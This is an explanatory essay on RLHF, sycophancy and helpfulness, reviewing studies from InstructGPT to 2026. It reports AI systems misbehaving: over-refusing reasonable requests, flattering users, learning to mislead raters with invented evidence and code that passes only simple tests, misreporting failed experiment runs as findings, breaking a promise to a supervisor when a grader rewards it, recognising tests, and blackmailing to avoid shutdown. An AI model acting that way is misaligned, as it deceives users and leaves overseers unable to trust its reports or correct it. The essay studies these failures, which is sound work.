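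The trained models also refused some reasonable requests, a drawback those benchmarks didn't reveal. When the researchers gave them 20 logical requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 5 (25 percent) and the Llama model refused 8 (40 percent). Chen and colleagues still concluded that the training had not led to over-rejection, because the models mostly complied and explained their refusals. With only 20 requests, the true rates are very uncertain, and any refusal rate from about 9 to 49 percent would fit GPT-4o-mini's result. One possible reason for the refusals is that all 300 training requests deserved a rejection, so the models weren't trained to tell good requests from bad ones.

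The researchers call the original behavior sycophancy, meaning that a model agrees with users at the expense of accuracy. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025) describes sycophancy as a possible result of taking helpfulness too far, since assuming the user is right makes an answer seem more helpful. But someone who confuses two drug names may not want agreement and would probably be glad to be corrected.

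These models are now old, but newer ones also pass on false claims. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study, published in February 2026, that tested nine leading models with more than a million prompts. The models could repeat false medical claims from realistic hospital notes or social media discussions. In such cases the user may not believe the false claim, because it comes from a document they want the model to use.

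### Asking before answering

With the letter to the landlord, the model could find out what the user wants by asking whether they would stay if the rent were lower. InstructGPT's training did little to encourage such questions. Each training episode ended after one answer, so the reward for asking a question depended only on how the reward model scored the question itself, not on any better letter it might lead to.

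In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) argue that this is a general weakness of training with human feedback, which mainly rewards single replies. A model might earn one high score for writing a good introduction to an article and another for a good conclusion, even though the two don't fit together.

Asking isn't always better. Suppose the model's best guess about what the user wants is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs the user c minutes to correct, and a question costs q minutes. Asking saves time on average when

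(1 − p) × c > q

If the guess is right 70 percent of the time and a wrong letter takes five minutes to fix, fixes take an average of a minute and a half per letter, so a 30-second question is worth asking. If the guess is right 95 percent of the time, the average drops to 15 seconds, and the question would take more time than it saves.

To teach a model when to ask, Wu and colleagues scored each reply by how the rest of the conversation was likely to go:

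MR(reply) = E[R(conversation so far + reply + future turns | g)]

MR stands for "multiturn-aware reward", g is the user's goal, and E is an average over possible continuations. Collecting these continuations from real people would be slow and expensive, so a second language model plays the user. It knows the goal, which the model in training doesn't, and the two continue the conversation for a limited number of turns. The reward for the whole conversation is approximately

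R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement

Task success compares the final result with a known solution, such as the answer to a math problem. The middle term subtracts up to 1 for text the user has to read or write, and λ sets how quickly this penalty grows. Another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. Asking a question lowers the reward slightly because it adds text, but the user's answer can offset this if it leads to a better result.

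The researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in this way for writing documents, writing code and solving math problems. They compared it with the original model, and with the original model after telling it to ask questions. These are the results for the version trained with DPO on fresh conversations:

| Measure | Original | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
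| Documents: similarity to the target text (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code: programs that passed their tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Math: correct final answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Math: tokens per conversation | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |
| Documents: interactivity, from 0 to 100 | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Telling the model to ask questions helped, but it sometimes asked them when it already had the information it needed. The trained model did better on every measure and used fewer words.

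Wu and colleagues also checked whether the gain came from looking ahead or from what they rewarded. On the document task, they trained another model to maximize the same mix of success, efficiency and interactivity, but scored only its immediate reply. The models trained on simulated future turns did better.

Interactivity improved by far the most, but this is the least convincing result because the reward included a rating of much the same thing. The gains in finished work were smaller, at 1.8 to 4 points over the model told to ask questions. The simulated user also had a definite goal and was always available to answer questions, unlike some real users.

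The researchers therefore had 201 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, write documents with an AI assistant. Satisfaction was 17.6 percent higher with CollabLLM, and participants spent 10.4 percent less time. Participants described the other models as passively agreeing with them. Unlike OpenAI's labelers, they had used the assistants' help themselves, although they were writing for pay rather than for their own purposes.

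### When users can't explain what is wrong

A question helps only if the user can answer it. When a response misses the point, users also have to notice and describe the problem, and they rarely do. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which only about 4 percent contained feedback on the model's responses. Much of that feedback was vague, such as "wrong" or "The flow is not natural". Some users who gave no feedback were no doubt satisfied, so the 4 percent figure doesn't show how many had a complaint.

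People often give each other good feedback at work or in sports, so the researchers interviewed 16 regular users to find out why they don't do the same with AI. They grouped the obstacles into four barriers: common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. All four could arise with the letter to the landlord. The user may not know how much of the earlier conversation the model can still use, or may be unable to check what it wrote about notice periods. They may feel that the letter is too cold but be unable to say which sentence makes it so, or may write only "try again" without saying what to change.

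The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface with six aids designed to lower these barriers. Twenty people completed tasks with both FeedbackGPT and ChatGPT, and they gave more frequent and better feedback with FeedbackGPT. The study is small, but it suggests that people have more to say about a response than they express in an ordinary chat window. Such feedback is useful because the models that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested fixed more problems when given the user's complaint.

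Corrections can also come too late. Sharma and colleagues describe research in which models performed much worse when they received information gradually than when everything was in the first message, because they stuck to early guesses even as the user clarified the request. A model that guesses the tenant wants to leave might keep the June departure in every later draft, even after the tenant has asked for a lower rent.

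Real conversations about programming show a similar pattern. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 378 multi-turn conversations. Models failed to follow instructions notably more often when asked to fix bugs or reorganize code than when asked for information, probably because those tasks carry the unstated condition that everything that already works must keep working.

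Users also became less satisfied as the conversations got longer, and more of the later turns went to correcting errors. Length itself may not be the cause, because users had no reason to continue if the first answer solved their problem. The conversations came from public collections that mostly involve older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Good benchmark scores, unfinished work

The strongest models of late 2026 are far better at following instructions, but they can still miss the purpose of a task. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested this on its own staff's work. Its October round used 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

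*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch's staff graded six models by the standards they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. At the time, GPT-6 Astra also shared first place on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

Hong and colleagues call 65 percent "still a failed task" because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for changes. The models may also have met the easier requirements first, so 65 percent doesn't mean they are two thirds of the way to doing the job. For example, they could propose promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

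For one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return any answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. It had followed the instruction to run an experiment, but anyone relying on the result would have been misled. On another task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while Epoch's designer made a simple one.

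The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported on six newer models. None met the standard for employees on any task, not even the two in the title, which led Epoch's index. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two were roughly tied on the index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to keep their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

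These results don't separate a lack of skill from a failure to work out what Epoch wanted. A more detailed prompt might have prevented the mistake with the token limit, perhaps by telling the model to check that every run could finish. But the person writing the prompt would have had to foresee the problem, which is something employers expect researchers to do. The graders worked at Epoch, so unlike OpenAI's labelers, they could judge whether a chart suited the organization that asked for it.

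### The risk of paternalism

If helping sometimes means departing from an instruction, a model might start overruling people. For example, a tenant who asks for a letter giving notice may simply want to leave. If the model writes a letter asking for lower rent instead, it replaces the tenant's decision with a guess about what the tenant wants.

Better guesses would not fully answer this objection. Even if staying in the apartment would be bad for the tenant, most people would say the choice is the tenant's. Someone also has to define what is good for users. A company that wants people to spend as much time as possible on its platform could train a model to keep them talking and call this concern for their well-being.

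Defenders of a broader kind of helpfulness can reply that a model can consider more than the instruction and still follow it. The model could write the letter as requested and add one sentence pointing out that the letter commits the tenant to leaving in June. Telling someone that acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug also doesn't override a choice, because the person hasn't yet had the facts to make one.

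Wu and colleagues avoid part of the problem by rewarding progress toward the user's own goal rather than someone else's idea of what the user should want. But in their simulations, that goal was set before the conversation began. Real users may still be deciding what they want, and a question such as "would you like to negotiate?" can influence their decision. The researchers also chose to reward engagement, but a user in a hurry might prefer a less engaging assistant that finishes sooner.

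Adding information has drawbacks too. A warning on every letter would be as tiresome as InstructGPT's reluctance to say what happens to the pumpkin, and the models that learned to reject illogical drug requests also refused some sensible ones. Whether a model should interrupt depends on how likely the user is to be mistaken and how much harm the mistake would do. With the two drug names, the mistake is certain, the harm could be serious and the correction takes one sentence. With the letter, the request doesn't show whether the tenant is mistaken, but giving up a home is hard to undo, so a short question is reasonable. If the tenant only wants the letter to sound more light-hearted, there is very little to be mistaken about, and the model should just rewrite it.

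## When raters approve of answers that do not help them

Suppose a tenant tells a model they are sure their landlord must give 90 days' notice before raising the rent, when the law where they live requires only 30. One answer agrees and praises the tenant for knowing their rights, while another politely corrects them. The correction is more useful, but a rater who doesn't know the law might well prefer the first answer, and training on that preference teaches the model to agree.

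### From a rater's mistake to the model's behavior

Raters judge what they can see at the time. Someone comparing two answers to a tenant's question about a rent increase sees a friendly tone and a confident explanation, but doesn't see the tenant refuse to pay the increase and fall behind on the rent. Raters like some errors, such as praise for a weak essay, and miss others, such as a bug in a program they have no time to test. In both cases the worse answer ranks higher, and the reward model, which learns only from rankings, gives higher scores to answers with the same flaw.

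Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer the answer that agrees with the tenant. The reward model turns a difference in scores into a probability, so it matches the raters' choices when

σ(gap) = 0.6, which gives gap = log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.4

Reinforcement learning then makes agreement more likely. In a fully optimized model, the odds of agreeing grow by a factor of exp(gap / β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. If the model agreed with the tenant 10 percent of the time before training, these would be the results:

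| β | How often the optimized model agrees |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 0.2 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 86% |
| 0.02 (InstructGPT's setting) | Nearly always |

A real training run may stop well short of these limits, but it moves toward them. If only 40 percent of raters had preferred the flattering answer, the gap would be −0.4, and the same training would nearly eliminate that answer. Mistaken raters therefore do little damage as long as they are a minority.

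Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a more general version of this. When a user holds a false belief, optimization makes agreement more common exactly when

average of exp(r / β) over agreeing answers > average of exp(r / β) over correcting answers

where r is the reward and both averages cover the answers the model gave before this training. If optimization is weak, this amounts to comparing the average scores of the two groups. If it is strong, the highest-scoring answers matter most. For example, suppose every correction scores 1, nine out of ten agreeing answers score 0, and the tenth is so well written that it scores 3. The agreeing answers average only 0.3, so with a β of 10 the model corrects users more often than before. With a β of 1, the tenth answer outweighs the other nine, and the model agrees more often.

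In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues often found higher rewards for agreement, and the gap predicted which way a model's behavior would shift.

### Sycophancy in the assistants of 2023

The InstructGPT study didn't test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in five assistants whose developers had used human feedback: two versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2. They found it in four situations:

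- The assistants gave more positive feedback on a poem, an argument or a math solution when the user claimed to like it or to have written it.
- They often backed down when the user doubted a correct answer and asked "Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.
- They were less accurate when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The largest drop was 27 percent, for Llama 2.
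- They often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem, even though they named the right poet when asked directly.

To test whether human raters favor this behavior, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train a helpful assistant. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers for 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and fitted a statistical model to predict the human choice from those labels. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors.

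The effect was modest, however, as no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A 56 percent preference corresponds to a score gap of 0.24, a little over half the gap in the tenant example. Raters also favored truthful answers, so an assistant would do best when it agreed with a user who was right.

The conflict between approval and help appears when the user is wrong. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write persuasive answers that agreed with them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these answers above a bare correction 95 percent of the time, perhaps partly because the corrections explained nothing. It usually scored a correction higher if it also explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 percent of the time. Five human judges compared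 each pair of answers. They also generally preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was unusually hard because the judges had no internet access and the sycophantic answers were the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

Optimizing for the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 gave more biased feedback and repeated more of users' mistakes. But when the researchers drew up to 32 answers from a related model and kept the highest-scoring one, the chosen answers repeated fewer mistakes and were less influenced by users' suggestions. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so the human preferences used during reinforcement learning couldn't have been the only cause.

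### Training that misled its raters

Errors that raters miss are harder to study, because researchers need to know the right answer when the raters don't. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

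The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters using PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT. They had people judge answers to 250 problems for each task without telling them whether the model had produced an answer before or after training. They hired 35 experienced readers through Upwork to judge answers to the questions and gave them three minutes per answer. They recruited 10 students who knew Python to judge the programs and gave them ten minutes each, during which they could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

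The question-answering model had two versions, each with its own reward model. One reward model learned from general votes in Chatbot Arena, and the other from people who had judged arguments about the same kind of question without a time limit. These are the changes from before training to after it:

| Task and reward | Approval by raters | Raters' mistakes | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
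| Questions, general votes | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of the task | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more correct than before, so nearly all of the higher approval was undeserved. With the second reward model, raters choosing between two answers were wrong more than half the time.

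Before training, the question-answering model often made obvious errors, such as switching from defending one answer to defending the other, or inventing evidence that made no sense. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence included convincing statistics. The programs became harder to read, so the students relied more on their own small tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set, compared with 58.3 percent for the earlier model's program.

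Carelessness doesn't explain the result. Raters used the full three minutes for the questions both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. Reinforcement learning by itself was not the problem either. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether their answers were actually correct, the models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often.

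The programming reward was cruder than a learned reward model because a program had to pass only the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this rule after watching students write two or three simple tests per program, and it matched students' judgments almost as well as the students matched each other. The models were also small and the time limits short, so the exact figures may not apply to other models or to raters with much more time. But the raters here had more time than many people spend voting on a chatbot's answer.

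### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI later saw a similar failure in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On April 24, 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

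A few made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest critique of a business plan 0.5 higher than empty praise, while the thumbs signal scores the praise 1 point higher. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight and the thumbs signal has the rest, the critique scores 0.2 higher overall. If the main signal's weight falls to 60 percent, the praise scores 0.1 higher. The thumbs signal can still be useful for other prompts, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

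OpenAI's tests before the launch generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But the release process did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favorable numbers and released the update because users had responded well.

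An A/B test of this kind has the same weakness as a win rate. If training has taught a model to win approval by flattering people, asking more people whether they approve won't reveal the problem.

OpenAI completed the release on April 25. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the model's previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

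In its longer account on May 2, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try updates early. It also said it would block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests looked good. The company called its explanation of the cause an early assessment, and it didn't report results from removing only the thumbs signal. So the episode is stronger evidence that approval can hide sycophancy from a developer than that the thumbs signal caused it.

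### What flattering advice does to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. Some of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 2,000 cases where the forum's users had decided they were, the models endorsed the person's actions 51 percent of the time on average. They also endorsed 47 percent of actions the researchers had collected as harmful, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

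The Decoder describes one of the cases, in which someone hung their trash on a tree because a park had no trash cans. The top reply on Reddit explained that visitors are supposed to take their trash home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said the lack of cans was unfortunate.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a more critical model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model felt about 25 percent more "in the right" and were about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply.

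Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic model's quality higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Training on these ratings would have rewarded the model whose advice made them less willing to reconcile. Writing the reply in a neutral, machine-like style didn't significantly reduce its influence, so correcting ratings for style would probably not solve this.

An exploratory analysis in the earlier preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), suggests that the effect occurred partly because the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. But the experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologized. Nobody established who was right in the real conflicts, either, so some participants may have had good reason to feel more confident.

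### How much human preferences are to blame

Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often the right response. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for a correction or qualification. In a study for Meta, they had a language model label the claims and answers in three sets of human preferences. On a sample, the model's labels matched human judgments about 92 percent of the time.

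They first measured how often people preferred the more agreeable answer, whether or not the user was right:

| Preferences | More agreeable answer won | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable answer won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowd workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena users | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, from five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59 percent of the time in the first two sets, close to the 60 percent in the example with the tenant. It won only 52 percent of the time in the third set.

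The preference for agreeable answers was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, as with correct factual claims. But when users made a moral claim that was wrong, Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favored the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the difference depends partly on who rates the answers and what the raters are asked to consider. The three sets also contain different prompts and answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the raters.

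In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) offer the strongest evidence against the usual explanation. They tested three open models, SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, for sycophancy at each stage of training. Their three tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure, how often it adopted the user's opinions, and how much it flattered users who asked for personal advice.

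After supervised fine-tuning, every model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 percent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five. The fine-tuning data also contained far more text than the preference data, and the datasets most strongly associated with sycophancy in each model's training data were all from supervised fine-tuning.

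Learning from demonstrations made all three models less likely to give up correct answers, but more likely to adopt users' opinions and to flatter them. SmolLM3's score on personal advice rose from 41.2 to 76.6 percent. The biggest later increase came in the stage that rewarded Olmo 3 for answers a program could check, when its score for adopting users' opinions rose from 81.8 to 93.5 percent. No human raters took part in that stage, so their preferences can't have caused the increase directly.

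These findings weaken the claim that human rankings are the main source of sycophancy, but they don't contradict the mechanism, because preference training reduces sycophancy if raters favor corrections on average and increases it if they favor agreement. The developers of the three models also used DPO or a similar method rather than PPO. Demonstrations may also reflect preferences, since people choose which ones to include and other models often write them. A model trained to please raters can pass on its sycophancy through the demonstrations it writes.

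### When a model pursues the grader's approval

A sycophantic model may have learned only that agreeable answers go with certain prompts, without representing its raters. A reward-seeking model, by contrast, bases its behavior on what it believes its grader will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Its graders were automated, so this is a related failure rather than a case of misleading human raters.

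While a grader rewards what users want, a reward-seeking model and a helpful one behave the same. To separate them, the researchers gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents according to which the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often they used single quotes:

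gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers them) − logit(rate when leadership prefers them)

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers made similar comparisons between the grader and users.

They applied this to four stages of an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later stages sided more with the grader against both users and leadership. The gaps between users and leadership changed much less, so the model had not just become more responsive to documents in general. The trend was clear on some tasks and mixed on others.

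A second experiment used a choice with more at stake. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its programming task only by using it. Højmark and colleagues again trained two copies, one to believe that the grader rewarded finishing the task while leadership wanted honesty, and one to believe the reverse. These are the rates at which each broke the promise:

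| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model broke its promise about 87 percent of the time even without the documents. Documents describing a grader that rewarded finishing therefore changed little, while documents describing one that rewarded honesty nearly stopped the behavior. The model's honesty depended on what it expected to be rewarded, which makes the improvement less encouraging. The results describe experimental versions of o3, not the one OpenAI released, and the invented documents may have influenced the models in unintended ways.

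### Feedback after the consequences

One remedy is to delay the rating until people know how an answer turned out. The tenant who was wrong about the notice period might rate a cheerful answer highly today and poorly after hearing from the landlord's lawyer. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tried a faster version in which the rater sees a simulated outcome before giving feedback.

Their main test was a shopping assistant. A customer needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant which of three options had it. The researchers measured how well the purchase worked out:

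- 0 if the customer bought nothing;
- −1 if the product lacked the required feature;
- otherwise, the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

If the cheapest 8K television cost $2,000 and the customer paid $2,500 for another suitable one, the score would be 0.8.

When the assistant was trained on feedback given right after the conversation, customers' satisfaction rose while the value of their purchases fell below zero. In one example, none of the televisions had 8K resolution, but this assistant claimed that two did. An assistant trained with simulated outcomes said that none did. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. Its outcomes don't depend on how attractive the assistant made a product sound, so the assistant no longer earns a reward for raising false hopes.

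A language model played the customers and raters during training, but the researchers then tested the assistants on 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

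People rated the assistants almost equally at first, so an immediate comparison would have missed nearly all the difference. This is good evidence for delayed feedback where the outcome is clear, as it is with a television's resolution. It is harder to simulate whether someone should change careers. Some people also never discover a mistake. A person who keeps using a flattering assistant and never apologizes to a friend may stay satisfied with its advice, so OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction wouldn't necessarily help them.

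### Better raters, assistance and tests

Asking more people to judge each answer helps only if most of them are right. If 60 percent of raters prefer the answer that flatters the tenant, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will prefer it 68 percent of the time, and the score gap grows from 0.4 to almost 0.8. If only 40 percent prefer it, a majority of five will prefer it 32 percent of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that shared working conditions can bias many raters in the same direction, which checking whether they agree won't reveal.

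There is limited evidence that using more careful raters would help. Wen and colleagues used one reward model trained on judgments made without a time limit, and the language model trained with it still misled the raters who later evaluated it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found differences between datasets that suggest choosing and instructing raters differently could matter, but measuring how much would require an experiment that holds the prompts and answers constant.

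Raters could also get help, for example from a second model that criticizes an answer, writes tests for a program or argues the other side. Wen and colleagues noted that most studies of such assistance hadn't tested it on errors that mislead people, so its benefit there was mostly unknown. They tried an automated detector that had been almost perfect at spotting faulty code from a deliberately sabotaged model, but it did little better than chance on their own models.

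Replacing the raters with an AI judge can bring the same bias back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using judges whose instructions emphasized qualities such as empathy and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models whose judges were told to play down those qualities. The researchers had picked qualities likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen qualities had no consistent effect.

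Changing what the reward favors has a clearer effect. The Claude 2 reward model selected less sycophantic answers when Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers before the text it scored. An ideal reward model that always favored truthful answers reduced sycophancy further. For the hardest misconceptions, they drew 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic and kept the one with the highest score. That answer was sycophantic about 75 percent of the time with the ordinary reward model and about 25 percent with the ideal one. Wen and colleagues' models trained on actual correctness also show how much a better reward can help, but developers can use such a reward only where they can check the answers.

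Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest correction that keeps optimization from making a model more sycophantic. To apply it, a developer has to recognize which beliefs are false, and the correction doesn't remove sycophancy the model already had. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend also choosing pretraining text and demonstrations to limit sycophancy.

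Sycophancy tests can stop a developer from releasing a bad model, though they don't improve the model by themselves. OpenAI had no such test in its release process in April 2025, and having one might have given the expert testers' doubts more weight against the A/B results. OpenAI's two explanations don't include sycophancy scores from before and after the promised changes, so they don't show how well its new tests work. A reward-seeking model could also pass a test because it recognizes what the grader wants. Højmark and colleagues saw models do this when a prompt described the grader's preference. One version of o3 wrote that it should choose what users wanted because graders would reward that.

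## What the finding has been taken to show about alignment

Researchers have drawn four main conclusions from the InstructGPT study: that aligning a language model is practical and cheap, that the training mostly brought out abilities GPT-3 already had, that the work sped up commercial AI, and that human approval is the wrong goal for training. More than one of these can be true, and people who worked on the study have argued for most of them.

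### Alignment as a practical problem

Ouyang and colleagues drew four lessons for alignment research. The training cost little compared with pretraining, and mixing in pretraining text prevented most of the damage to other abilities, so developers had little reason to skip it. The ability to follow instructions carried over to some code and foreign-language tasks. The method also worked on real customers' requests, whereas earlier alignment research had been "rather abstract", consisting of theory, small artificial settings and public datasets.

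The researchers also defended improving the models they had instead of theorizing about models that didn't exist yet, because experiments on real models showed them what worked. They acknowledged that this approach doesn't directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. But they pointed out that several proposals for aligning such systems use RLHF as a component, and that OpenAI had already used it to train models to summarize books. That task has some of the same difficulty, because a person can't easily judge a summary of a book they haven't read.

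Applying these lessons to much more capable models requires assumptions that the study didn't test. Labelers could judge most of InstructGPT's answers because they could have written similar ones themselves, which won't be true of much harder tasks. Ouyang and colleagues said more research was needed on how well instruction-following generalizes as models become more capable.

The time needed for human feedback could change too. If ranking the answers to a prompt takes five minutes, ranking the answers to 33,000 prompts takes 2,750 hours. If each prompt instead calls for work that takes an expert a 40-hour week to check, 33,000 prompts take about 1.3 million hours.

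Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT team and later moved to Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that early in 2025 he had been getting "pretty nervous" about models trained heavily with reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o1 and o3 were often deceptive, and most of these models resorted to blackmail in tests to avoid being shut down.

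Later that year, Anthropic's models scored much better on its alignment tests. The main test is an automated audit, in which one model receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. Another model scores the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, did much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about as well aligned as Opus 4.5 by this measure.

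Leike thought the most important lesson was that simple interventions worked. To stop behavior like the blackmail, Anthropic added some supervised training data, prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for the reward model. From Sonnet 4.5 onward, the rate of this behavior was "essentially 0". These additions correspond closely to InstructGPT's three training steps, so their success is good evidence that the general approach still works on far more capable models.

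The audits could be misleading if models behave well only when they recognize a test. Anthropic found and removed a dataset that was making Opus 4.5 more likely to recognize tests. The final model recognized fewer tests and also misbehaved less, so Leike concluded that test recognition explained little of the improvement. He couldn't say whether this was true of other companies' models, and he called the audits "very imperfect".

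Leike was more optimistic than he had ever been, but he still considered aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem. Researchers were working "on easy mode", he wrote, because they could still read and understand what the models of January 2026 produced. This becomes less true as models surpass the people checking them at more tasks. He also reported little progress in 2025 on what he called hard fuzzy tasks, which lack a clear way to tell a good result from a bad one.

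He proposes to solve this by building a model that is as good at alignment research as people are, and trustworthy enough to work out how to align more capable systems. People could check such a model because alignment research is their own field. By then Claude was already writing almost all of his team's research code and reading most of the transcripts from its tests.

One reader of *Alignment is not solved* replied that science corrects mistakes because different people make different ones. If five reviewers each independently miss a subtle error 20 percent of the time, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases, but five copies of the same model might all miss it 20 percent of the time. Leike had suggested having models replicate the most interesting results many times, but this doesn't help much if every copy makes the same mistake.

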